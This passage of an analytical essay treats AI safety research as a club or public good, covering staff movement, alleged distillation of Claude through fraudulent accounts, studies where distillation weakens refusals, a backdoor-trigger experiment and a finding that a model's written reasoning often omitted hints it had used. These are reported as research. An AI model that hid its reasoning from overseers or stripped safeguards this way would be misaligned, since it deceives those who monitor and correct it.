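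California's ban on non-compete clauses seems to increase movement between companies, at least in computing. Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer found in 2006 that college-educated men in Silicon Valley's computer industry changed employers more often than those in computer clusters outside California. Rates were similarly high in the state's other computer clusters, which suggests that the cause is the law rather than something special about Silicon Valley. Outside computing, however, Californians changed employers no more often than people elsewhere. Michigan began to enforce non-compete clauses in 1985, apparently by accident, and Marx, Strumsky and Fleming found that inventors' mobility then fell by about 8% relative to other states.

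Britain allows noncompete clauses if they are reasonable. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was using them to keep some British staff from joining competitors for up to a year, on full pay.

Trade secret law applies in California too, but it protects documents and specific secrets much better than general skill. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI over employees who had left to work there. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the complaint in February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quotes her as writing that xAI pointed to eight departures but not to "any misconduct by OpenAI".

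The second version of xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI concerned a presentation that an xAI engineer, Xuechen Li, gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI alleged that OpenAI wanted to learn about reinforcement learning and other techniques for the later stages of training, when developers also do much of their alignment work. Lin permanently dismissed this version in June. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), she considered it routine to ask candidates about their past work. The ruling doesn't allow candidates to reveal secrets. xAI's separate case against Li, who denies wrongdoing, was still active when The Next Web published *Musk's trade secret case against OpenAI is dead* (2026).

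Know-how also gets out through conversation. All but one of the twelve links that Collins traced between laser laboratories grew out of an earlier connection, and in one case a researcher had been best man at the wedding of someone at the other laboratory. Nearly every laboratory preferred to help people who had something to offer in return. Researchers could also seem open while holding back, by answering a visitor's questions but volunteering nothing, knowing that the visitor wouldn't think to ask about the most important details. Friends at competing AI companies can share know-how over dinner, where a confidentiality agreement is hard to enforce. Joint projects between companies give staff more time to learn from each other.

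Training programmes pass on know-how deliberately. MATS, a programme in Berkeley, California, pairs newcomers with experienced alignment researchers, some of whom work at AI companies. Anthropic runs a fellowship in which its staff supervise outsiders' safety research. The fellows can later work for anyone, so competitors can hire people Anthropic helped train. Supervisors' time limits how much know-how spreads this way, since each supervisor can guide only a few beginners at once.

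### Safety staff who changed employers

In early 2026, safety staff moved in both directions between OpenAI and Anthropic. Andrea Vallone joined Anthropic's alignment team in January after three years at OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team* reports that Vallone had founded OpenAI's Model Policy research team and spent the past year leading work on how models should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependence or mental illness. In February, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on AI safety at Anthropic, to lead its preparations for severe risks from advanced AI, according to Noqta's *OpenAI Hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro as Head of Preparedness* (2026).

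Others moved between companies and independent organisations. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced a move from a charitable funder to a job helping to design Claude's character and constitution. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) described leaving Anthropic for METR. An evaluator that hires from a company's safety team learns how such a team works, which could help it judge the whole industry.

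OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, announced his departure in July 2026. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, says Heidecke had worked on tests for dangerous abilities and on reward systems based on written rules. OpenAI keeps the systems and the colleagues who worked on them, but loses his time and any know-how he had not shared.

Outsiders know what these people had worked on but not what they taught their new colleagues. A newcomer's most useful knowledge may be which approaches failed. If Claude became better at helping distressed users, the cause might be Vallone's experience, OpenAI's published work or something Anthropic had already started. Even Anthropic might find it hard to tell these causes apart.

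Know-how can also return to a company that has lost it. In January 2026, Kahn and Goldman reported in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* that key employees of Thinking Machines Lab were returning to OpenAI. These employees were not safety staff, but a safety researcher who returned would also bring back whatever they had learned elsewhere.

### How well know-how keeps free-riders out

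The laser and weapons studies support the idea that know-how protects its owner, since a rival with only the documents may need years to catch up. But most of the nuclear programmes lacked experienced foreign designers because governments tried to stop those designers from moving. An AI company in San Francisco, by contrast, can make a competitor's researcher a job offer.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a team's know-how would be worth $10 million to a rival over two years. The rival hires one member of the team for $1.5 million more than an ordinary recruit costs. After six months of settling in and teaching colleagues, the researcher can deliver 60% of that value. Then *v* is 0.6, *t* is 0.75 and *c* is 0.15, so the spillover share is 0.3. If a non-compete clause delays the researcher's start by a year, *t* falls to 0.25 and the share falls to 0.

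Hiring is also a form of free-riding, because the rival pays the researcher but not the company that funded the years of experiments the researcher learned from. A company that expects to lose people this way may spend less on developing their skills, which Fallick and colleagues recognise as a drawback of job-hopping in Silicon Valley. The company also loses the researcher's labour, which doesn't happen when a rival reads its paper.

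Know-how is mainly a barrier for rivals that can't attract experienced staff. These are often small or distant companies, and some are careless ones that safety researchers refuse to join. A large competitor nearby can hire the people it needs, though with a delay and at high salaries. This is unfortunate for safety, since the developers that most need help may be the least able to hire people who can provide it.

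### When AI systems do the research

AI systems now do a growing share of the research at the leading companies. They work from written instructions and leave behind code, notes and often a transcript of their reasoning. Their files may describe failed approaches that a human researcher might forget to mention. This turns some tacit know-how into documents, which are easier for new colleagues to search but also possible to steal. A departing employee could take far more in such files than anyone could remember. But a company can restrict and log access to files, and it is easier to prove in court that someone copied a file than that they used something they remembered.

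The files won't contain all of a team's know-how. The laser builders didn't know which details mattered, and a complete log wouldn't identify them either, because it records the important choices alongside thousands of trivial ones. An AI system's written reasoning may also leave out information the system used. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic put hints in test questions and checked whether models mentioned them in their reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of the cases where it had used it.

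The rest of an AI system's skill is in its weights. A company can copy this skill, unlike a person's, and use it on many projects at once if it has the computing power. If the company sells access to the model, its rivals can rent much of the same skill, although the contract may forbid them from using it to build a competing model. If the company keeps its best research model to itself, that skill is a club good, and no employee can take it to a new job in their head. Know-how could then protect a company better than it does now, provided that nobody steals the weights.

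People still have to choose the questions and decide whether to believe the answers, and they may get worse at both. MacKenzie points out that skills decay without practice, and warns that crews of highly automated weapons may lose the understanding they once gained from interpreting the data themselves. If that happened to a company's alignment researchers, a rival that hired them would gain less, but the company would also have fewer people able to notice when its AI systems made mistakes.

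## Safety-tuned model weights

Safety-tuned weights are the output of alignment research that an owner controls most completely. A company can sell access to a model without showing anyone its weights, which makes them harder to steal than know-how. Customers receive only the model's answers, and the company can close an account, raise the price or refuse service to a whole country. A company can hide a reward model just as thoroughly, but hiding its main model's weights doesn't stop it from selling access to that model.

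### Selling answers and keeping the file

Access to a model is a club good, since many subscribers can use the same weights and the company can keep everyone else out. Like Buchanan's swimming pool, it can get crowded. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that the Chinese company Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, because demand had overwhelmed its computers. The weights worked as well as before, but every answer takes up hardware that another customer could be using.

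A small company that can't make a safe model can rent one and build its product on it. Because the company pays for the safety it gets, it isn't free-riding.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Private or Public*, call language models quasi-public goods because one model can serve millions of people but its owner can restrict access. In their analysis, a company restricts access until the extra profit from restricting it further equals what the company would lose in future users, technology and reputation.

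They also score five model families from 0 to 1 on non-rivalry, non-excludability and net benefit to society, and average the three scores. On non-excludability, the open-weight families Qwen and Llama score 1.00 and 0.75, while Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all score 0.30. The overall ranking, with Llama first at 0.77 and Qwen second at 0.63, is less convincing. Qwen comes second mainly because it scores only 0.30 on non-rivalry, far below Claude's 0.98. The non-rivalry score is based on usage limits and numbers of users, which describe a company's servers, but anyone can run Qwen on their own computers however busy its developer's servers are.

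The scores for OpenAI's models fall from 0.86 for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 0.37 for GPT-4, released in 2023. The drop illustrates how much depends on the owner's choice. Keeping a file private was no harder in 2019, but OpenAI had much less to sell then.

### Safety and capability in one file

OpenAI could publish a safety classifier and keep its main models private because the classifier is a separate file. A company can't do this with safety that it has trained into the main model, because safety training adjusts the same weights that let the model write code or answer questions about chemistry. The company could publish just the adjustments, but these would be useful only to someone who already had the model from before the safety training.

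Releasing the weights of a safety-tuned model means releasing all its other capabilities too. A company might be willing to give its rivals safety training worth $10 million, but not if they would get a product that earns $1 billion a year along with it. It may also fear that people would misuse a powerful model. These concerns don't apply in the same way to a paper on how to train a model to refuse harmful requests, which is one reason a company can publish its safety papers while keeping its weights private.

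### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation gets around some of this control because a rival needs only the model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude by drawing more than 16 million exchanges from it through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By Anthropic's account, this broke its terms of service and its restrictions on access from China.

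MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for more than 150,000. Each account averaged about 700 exchanges, a number a busy customer could also reach. Anthropic says the campaigns stood out because coordinated accounts sent huge numbers of similar prompts about a few valuable skills. The companies got access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic closed.

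According to Anthropic, the companies mostly wanted Claude's skill at coding, reasoning and using software tools. DeepSeek also used Claude in place of a reward model to grade answers, and had it write replies about dissidents and party leaders that would get past censors. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

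These are one company's claims about its competitors. Anthropic says it identified the three companies from internet addresses, account details and, in some cases, reports from other firms, but outsiders can't check those records. It also used the accusations to argue for American export controls on advanced chips. None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the story. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, notes that Anthropic had not announced a lawsuit. Critics pointed out that Anthropic had itself agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over the books it used for training.

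In June, Anthropic also accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign against it so far, in a letter described in AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from the Chinese newspaper Global Times. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the claims an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said distillation was common across the industry. Anthropic agrees that distillation is legitimate when a company uses it on its own models.

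In July, American officials accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to make Kimi K3. China rejected the claim and said its AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026). *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July. Two weeks is too short to train such a model from scratch, but it could be long enough to add another model's answers at the last stage of training. MiniMax allegedly took only a day to change its distillation target.

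Several AI experts whom Shen quotes objected that the officials had offered no evidence and that nobody owns the copyright in a model's output. If they are right about copyright, a company has to rely on its contracts and on finding the accounts involved.

The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much a rival gained from them. By the autumn, American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of distillation, and Anthropic had accused seven. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that none of these disclosures measures how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI.

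### What a copy keeps

Anthropic writes that models made by illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain" its safeguards, but it gives no test results. The claim is plausible because a rival copies mainly what it asks about. Millions of requests for computer code will produce few refusals for the copy to learn from.

Even harmless training can weaken a model's existing refusals. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) used three pairs of open-weight models, each with a larger teacher and a smaller student from the same family. The students trained on a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, learning partly from those answers and partly from the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next word.

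Budathoki and colleagues trained the students once in plain text and once in a chat format, which marks where each speaker's turn begins. They measured how often the students complied with harmful requests. For each student, the table gives the test on which distillation in the chat format did the most damage. The last column shows the effect of training on the same collection without a teacher.

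| Student | Test | Before | Distilled, plain text | Distilled, chat format | No teacher, chat format |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% | 22.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% | 53.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% | 31.9% |

For Gemma and Qwen, training without a teacher did about as much damage as distillation. Further training of any kind may therefore be the main cause, although having a teacher made the damage much worse for Llama alone. The chat format also made all three students better at following instructions, so a developer who measured only usefulness would choose that format even though it was more harmful. The experiment used the teacher's probabilities, which a rival in the alleged campaigns wouldn't have if it saw only Claude's answers.

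Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, compared open models that had learned to reason step by step with ordinary versions of similar models. The results for models that had learned by distillation were mixed:

| Measure | Ordinary models | Distilled models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety score on harmful requests | 80% | 20% |
| Stereotyped answers to neutral prompts | 4.9% | 10.5% |
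| Refusals of harmless ethical questions | 0.5% | 32.0% |
| Toxicity score on neutral prompts | 17.7% | 20.3% |
| Leaks of personal data, after examples of refusing | 22.4% | 5.1% |

The distilled models complied with more harmful requests, but they also refused many more harmless questions and protected personal data better. All the models in the study had between 1.5 and 14 billion weights, so the pattern may differ in larger models.

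Some traits, however, pass to a copy without anyone intending it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a student model can pick up a teacher's traits from training data that seems unrelated to them, which they call subliminal learning. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) measured the strength of this effect in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*. They weakened a teacher's refusals by varying amounts, had it answer harmless questions, and trained an unaltered copy of the same model on the answers. They then gave both teacher and student 100 harmful requests.

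At the strongest setting, the Qwen teacher complied with 92% of the harmful requests, up from 4%. The student trained on its harmless answers complied with 60%, compared with 6% for a student that had learned from the unaltered teacher. The share of the teacher's change that reached the student was therefore

(60 − 6) / (92 − 4) ≈ 0.61

For Llama 2, the share reached only 0.32. A Llama student stayed almost fully safe when its teacher complied with 45% of harmful requests, but it complied with 25% when its teacher complied with 94%.

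König and colleagues measured how bad behaviour passes between copies of the same model, and they note that the effect may not occur between unrelated models. A rival that distils Claude therefore won't necessarily get Claude's safety too. The effect is a bigger concern for a company that makes small models from its own large ones.

Among the students that learned from unaltered teachers, Llama complied with 2% of harmful requests and Qwen with 6%, only slightly more than their teachers, so distillation doesn't always damage refusals. These students may have retained their refusals better than those of Budathoki and colleagues because they learned from answers that a model just like them had written.

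A rival that wants a closed model's safe behavior can try to copy it deliberately by asking about dangerous subjects and training on the refusals. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the three companies did this. Suppose the safety training is worth $10 million to a rival over two years, and a copy made for its coding skill keeps a fifth of that value and is ready after three months. The rival would have paid for the copying anyway, so *c* is 0. It has the copy for 21 of the 24 months, so the spillover share is 0.2 × 0.875, or about 0.18. The same copy might keep most of the coding skill.

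### Weights that anyone can download

An owner that publishes its model's weights can no longer stop others from using them, so both the safety and the capability become a public good. Krywko writes that this could suit Moonshot because it had too few computers to serve everyone who wanted Kimi K3. Other organisations could download the model and run it on their own hardware, which would spread it much further than Moonshot could alone.

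Open-weight models are now a few months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score on a capability index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka adds that the true gap could be longer, because companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

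Other measures give larger gaps than Raschka's figure for Kimi. The research group Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months from the length of tasks models can complete. The forum analysis *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. If developers of open models have trained on public test questions, even by accident, the public tests understate the gap.

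None of these figures measures safety, and open models' lag in safety may be larger or smaller than their lag in capability. Open-weight models do come with safety tuning, though its strength varies. Before any further training, the three student models that Budathoki and colleagues used complied with at most 3% of the harmful requests in one test, but with 16% to 36% in another. Developers of open models also seem to report less about safety. Of the eight reports or groups of reports that Kini and colleagues checked, all three on closed models included safety tests, but only two of the five on open models did.

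Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safety tuning. Releasing the weights therefore gives other people the model's capabilities without ensuring that they keep its safety tuning. A careful developer can also weaken the tuning by accident while adapting the model to a product, so the developer needs to repeat the safety tests afterwards.

A download doesn't include everything that went into the tuning either. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the training data information that the usual definition of open source requires. Mozilla does mention a Swiss public consortium that published its model's weights, data and training code. Without the data, a rival can study the safety tuning but can't easily repeat it on its own models.

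### Small public versions of private models

A company could instead keep its large model private and publish a smaller one based on it. In *Position*, Upadhyay, Bandi and two colleagues at the AI company Martian (2025) propose that governments require this. Any company that released a frontier model would have to publish an "analog" model one to three months later, with 0.5% to 5% as many weights. The analog would train on the same data and then learn from the large model by distillation, and anyone could use it under a permissive licence.

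Upadhyay and colleagues call analog models public goods. Outside researchers could look for faults in them and develop remedies, which the company could apply to its private model. Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an analog with 8 billion weights would cost $92,759, or about 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model. An analog of that size would suit an original with between 160 billion and 1.6 trillion weights, so the analog of a larger model would cost more.

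The proposal depends on whether remedies that work on a small model also work on a large one. In one supporting experiment, Oozeer, a co-author of the proposal, and colleagues used a small Qwen model that misbehaved when its input contained a hidden trigger. They found an adjustment that suppressed the misbehaviour, then transferred that adjustment to models three and six times as large. The trigger then worked less than 5% of the time, down from nearly 100%. Other researchers moved similar adjustments from models with 1 or 3 billion weights to one with 8 billion. These results are encouraging, but an analog would be 20 to 200 times smaller than its original. Upadhyay and colleagues accept that some behaviour may appear only in the largest models.

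Distillation also doesn't reliably preserve safety, so the analog would need its own safety training, and the estimate includes $8,603 of computing power for this. Outsiders might then find faults in that training that the large model doesn't have, or miss faults that the large model does have.

Attackers could study the analog too. If remedies carry over from small models to large ones, some attacks probably do as well. Upadhyay and colleagues would require a security check before release, and the delay of up to three months would give the company time to fix known problems. Neither measure would stop attackers from using the analog to find new problems.

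Companies may also worry about lost sales and trade secrets. Upadhyay and colleagues reply that an analog would be too weak to compete with the original, and they say Meta reported no measurable loss of revenue from publishing its Llama models. But Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so its experience is a poor guide for a company that depends on selling access to its models. The proposal would let companies keep their detailed training data private, but it also asks for training scripts or equivalent documentation, which a rival could learn from.

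The proposal's voluntary first year could test its main assumption. Each company could run the same safety tests on its analog and its large model, apply the same remedies to both, and publish how often the results agreed. Only the company can make this comparison, because nobody else has both sets of weights.

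## Sharing within a limited group of companies

A company can share a result with a few competitors instead of publishing it or keeping it secret. The largest AI companies have begun to do this, but so far they mostly exchange warnings about attacks and dangerous abilities rather than methods for training safer models.

### How large a club should be

Buchanan's swimming pool example shows how to find the best size for a club. If the pool costs $12,000 a year and the members split the cost equally, a third member cuts everyone's dues from $6,000 to $4,000, but a twelfth cuts them only from $1,091 to $1,000. The members should keep admitting people until the added crowding from the next one would outweigh the savings in dues. They have to choose the size of the pool at the same time, because a larger one costs more but has room for more people. They also need a fence, since few people would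 pay if they could swim for free.

One company's use of a safety output hardly interferes with another's, but each new member of the group might leak it, as with secret test questions. In an invented example, a shared database of attacks costs $12 million a year to run. Each member has an independent 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, and a leak would cost every member $20 million.

| Members | Each member's share of the cost | Each member's expected loss from leaks | Total |
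| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | $4.0 million | $1.2 million | $5.2 million |
| 6 | $2.0 million | $2.3 million | $4.3 million |
| 12 | $1.0 million | $4.3 million | $5.3 million |

Six members is the best size in this example, but an AI company can contribute discoveries as well as dues. If each new member's discoveries were worth $0.5 million a year to every other member, the existing members would always gain by admitting one more, because a new member never adds more than $0.4 million to anyone's expected loss. In practice, the later a company joined, the more of its discoveries the club would already have.

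### What companies share now

The main such group is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, member companies fund it through fees and supply its board. To join, according to the Forum's *Membership*, a company must be able to build or deploy frontier models, publish guidelines for managing their risks, and have a review process that can delay a release. It must also support safety research and help fund the Forum for at least three years.

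The technical condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because the Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. Moonshot would probably qualify, since its best open-weight model is only about three months behind the leading closed ones. It would still have to meet the other conditions and join a group that includes Anthropic, which has accused Moonshot of distillation.

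*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes an agreement that members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025 to share three kinds of information: weaknesses in models, including jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards); threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models; and abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons. Members may use what they receive only for safety and security. For example, a company could use another member's jailbreaks to generate training data for fixing the same weakness in its own model.

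The Frontier Model Forum calls the agreement voluntary. The text is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether it penalizes a member that shares nothing. In February 2026, the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. In May, its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* added that the exchanges had led to concrete improvements at member companies. Neither document gives the number of exchanges or names a safeguard that changed because of them.

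Alignment methods don't fit easily into the agreement's three categories of weaknesses, threats and dangerous abilities. A better way to train a model on its constitution, for example, is none of these. The mention of safety protocols suggests that members sometimes share more than warnings, but the agreement doesn't seem to cover most of what an alignment team produces.

OpenAI and Anthropic made a smaller arrangement in 2025. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that each company ran its internal tests on the other's publicly available models. Both companies published their findings. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with simulated misuse more readily than Claude did. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in tests for made-up answers.

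Each company benefited from the other's tests without building them. Neither had to hand over its testing methods, although the test questions would normally have passed through the other company's servers. Felstead considers it a weakness that the companies tested only models already on sale. Testing unreleased models could catch faults before customers did, but it would also show a competitor what was coming next.

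### What companies have announced

On 15 September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the three companies had in mind a self-regulatory body like the one that oversees American brokers.

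Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, summarises what unnamed people told The Information about the plan. The three companies hoped to launch the body by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. The reports do not explain how it would enforce its standards. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but the White House failed to agree on an order that would have provided it.

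A body that publishes testing standards could improve safety without any company sharing its research. A published standard is a public good, since anyone can read it and try to meet it. But a company whose model fails the test still needs a method for making it safer, and its competitors could keep their methods private.

On 29 September President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, now part of SpaceX. The companies agreed to adopt strong internal controls, have an independent auditor check them, and set up a board committee to review the auditor's reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and that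 Trump called it "morally binding".

Trump also said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). None of the steps just described would have them do that, because each company hires an auditor and its own board reads the results. By early December the signatories had agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and had set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Even if they keep to this timetable, the accord would make them check their own safety work without obliging them to share it.

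### Members who hold back

A club can deal with one kind of free-riding by charging dues. The Forum's members have to help pay for its exchange of warnings in order to use it. Some of what they support, such as a fund for independent safety research, also benefits companies that pay nothing, but six companies sharing the bill is better than each waiting for another to pay.

A member can pay its dues and still withhold its best work. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a club has six members and that sharing a year's discoveries costs each of them $1 million in staff time and lost advantage. Each member's discoveries are worth $0.5 million to every other member. If they all share, each receives discoveries worth $2.5 million, for a net gain of $1.5 million. A member that withholds its discoveries while the others share gains the full $2.5 million.

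The club could threaten to expel any member it catches keeping quiet. If membership is worth $1.5 million a year for three more years, expulsion would cost a member $4.5 million. Keeping quiet to save $1 million would then pay only if the chance of getting caught were below about 22%.

That chance depends on the type of discovery. If a jailbreak works on several companies' models, another member will probably find it eventually, and may notice that one company had already fixed it. A private training method leaves much less evidence, because competitors see only the finished model's answers. A club can therefore enforce a rule to share warnings better than a rule to share methods, which may be one reason the Forum concentrates on warnings.

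Members can also keep quiet because they fear the consequences of sharing. The Forum's May 2026 brief warns that sharing quickly loses its value if members think it will expose them to penalties, lawsuits or competitive disadvantage. It recommends keeping the exchange separate from compulsory incident reports to governments, so that a company doesn't trigger a legal duty by warning a competitor. This would probably encourage candour, but it would also tell the public less about how well the exchange works.

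### Companies left outside

Buchanan's rule for the best size of a club counts only the members' interests, which is reasonable for a swimming club. But an AI safety club also has to consider outsiders, because an outsider without a safety method may cause a disaster that harms the members too.

In the earlier example of three companies, each with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, a method that halved the risk at all three would cut the total from about 27% to 14%. If two companies formed a club and kept the method from the third, the total would be about 19%, so the club would achieve nearly two-thirds of the possible reduction. But if the outsider were a careless company with a 30% risk, the club would achieve only about a third of the possible reduction.

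The Forum's conditions make the second case more likely. A company needs a record of safety work to join, which reduces the risk of leaks and misuse but excludes the companies that need the most help. Those companies might not want to join anyway, since they would have to pay fees and publish their safety guidelines.

Some makers of open-weight models belong to the Forum. Amazon and Meta, which have both released open weights, are members, but Moonshot and DeepSeek are not. The planned standards body may start with fewer developers. 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting, writes that Meta and many open-weight developers would probably not be in the first round of evaluations. The organisers had not decided who could join, and some people in the industry feared that the body would become a barrier to new competitors, especially developers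 of open models.

The Forum plans to try sharing information with frontier companies that are not members. It also wants to distribute tools that are too sensitive to publish. These plans could reduce the risk from non-members without making them full members, but the Forum has not named any company that will take part.

### Publishing to everyone or sharing with members

Publishing alignment methods lets everyone use them, including companies that no group would admit. It also lets outsiders find mistakes, whereas the members of a group might all adopt a flawed method because the people best placed to criticise it had never seen it. Publishing also costs little to administer, while a group needs lawyers, secure systems and someone to decide which companies to admit.

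Sharing within a limited group is better than publishing when the information would help attackers, such as a working jailbreak or the warning signs that Anthropic's nuclear classifier is based on. Within such a group, companies may also share results that they would otherwise keep secret. For example, a company's lawyers may refuse to let it publish an embarrassing failure but allow it to tell five competitors under a confidentiality agreement.

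Some safety methods also make models more capable. This is a reason to be careful about publishing them, but a weaker reason to share them only among frontier companies. Doing so would keep the methods from companies that are behind, but it would speed up the companies building the most powerful models, whose next models are the most likely to have new dangerous abilities.

Whether a group helps also depends on what its members would have done without it. Sharing a method with five competitors makes the industry safer if the developer would otherwise have kept it secret, but less safe if the developer would otherwise have published it. RLHF and constitutional AI both spread through papers. If companies normally released alignment methods through the Forum instead, developers like DeepSeek would lose access to work they can now read for free.

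Publication seems the better choice for most alignment methods, because most papers on training a model to be honest or to follow a constitution give attackers little help, and developers outside the group may need them badly. Jailbreaks and detailed warning signs should be shared only within the group, at least at first. Members could fix a weakness privately and then publish the lesson, much as security researchers often give a software company about 90 days to repair a fault before describing it publicly. If a lesson stayed useful for two years, outsiders would lose only an eighth of that time to a three-month delay.

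### When cooperation may break competition law

American competition law limits what a club of rivals can do. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as those that fix prices or limit output, without considering whether they had any benefits. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead applies these principles to several kinds of safety cooperation:

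| Kind of cooperation | Legal risk, according to Felstead |
| --- | --- |
| Testing each other's models, or sharing reports of incidents | Unlikely to be serious |
| Exchanging technical information | Higher if it reveals prices or release dates |
| One company deciding by itself to pause development | Little |
| A contract under which several companies pause together | Considerable, because it limits output |
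| Pausing when a shared auditor fails another company's model | May count as a limit on output, though the auditor's independence helps the defence |
| Pausing because the law requires it | None |

Sharing safety methods carries much less legal risk than agreeing to slow down. Felstead accepts that most research cooperation would probably survive a legal challenge, but argues that uncertainty alone can deter companies. Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on the subject in 2024. That December, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, in place since 2000.

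Felstead's preferred remedies include creating a new exemption, modelled on a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks, and amending a 1993 law on joint research. The 1993 law already guarantees the rule of reason to companies that research together under a contract, and those that notify the government can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times the loss. But it excludes agreements that restrict output, so Felstead suggests a narrow exception for temporary safety pauses.

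Most of the competition-law experts quoted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) oppose an antitrust exemption for companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new abilities. Some argued that existing law can already distinguish genuine safety cooperation from a cartel. Others argued that such agreements carry an obvious legal risk whatever their motive, so companies need an exemption or official guidance. The most common answer was to reject an exemption but welcome guidance, such as a letter in which the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a particular plan.

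One respondent pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". American carmakers faced such an accusation over their agreement on smog devices. Another respondent cited the Supreme Court's 1978 decision against the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court rejected safety as an excuse for suppressing competition.

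Fear of the law has not stopped the largest companies from cooperating. Lehane said in September 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google needed no exemption to work together on safety. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have still proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and Chinese attempts to take companies' data.

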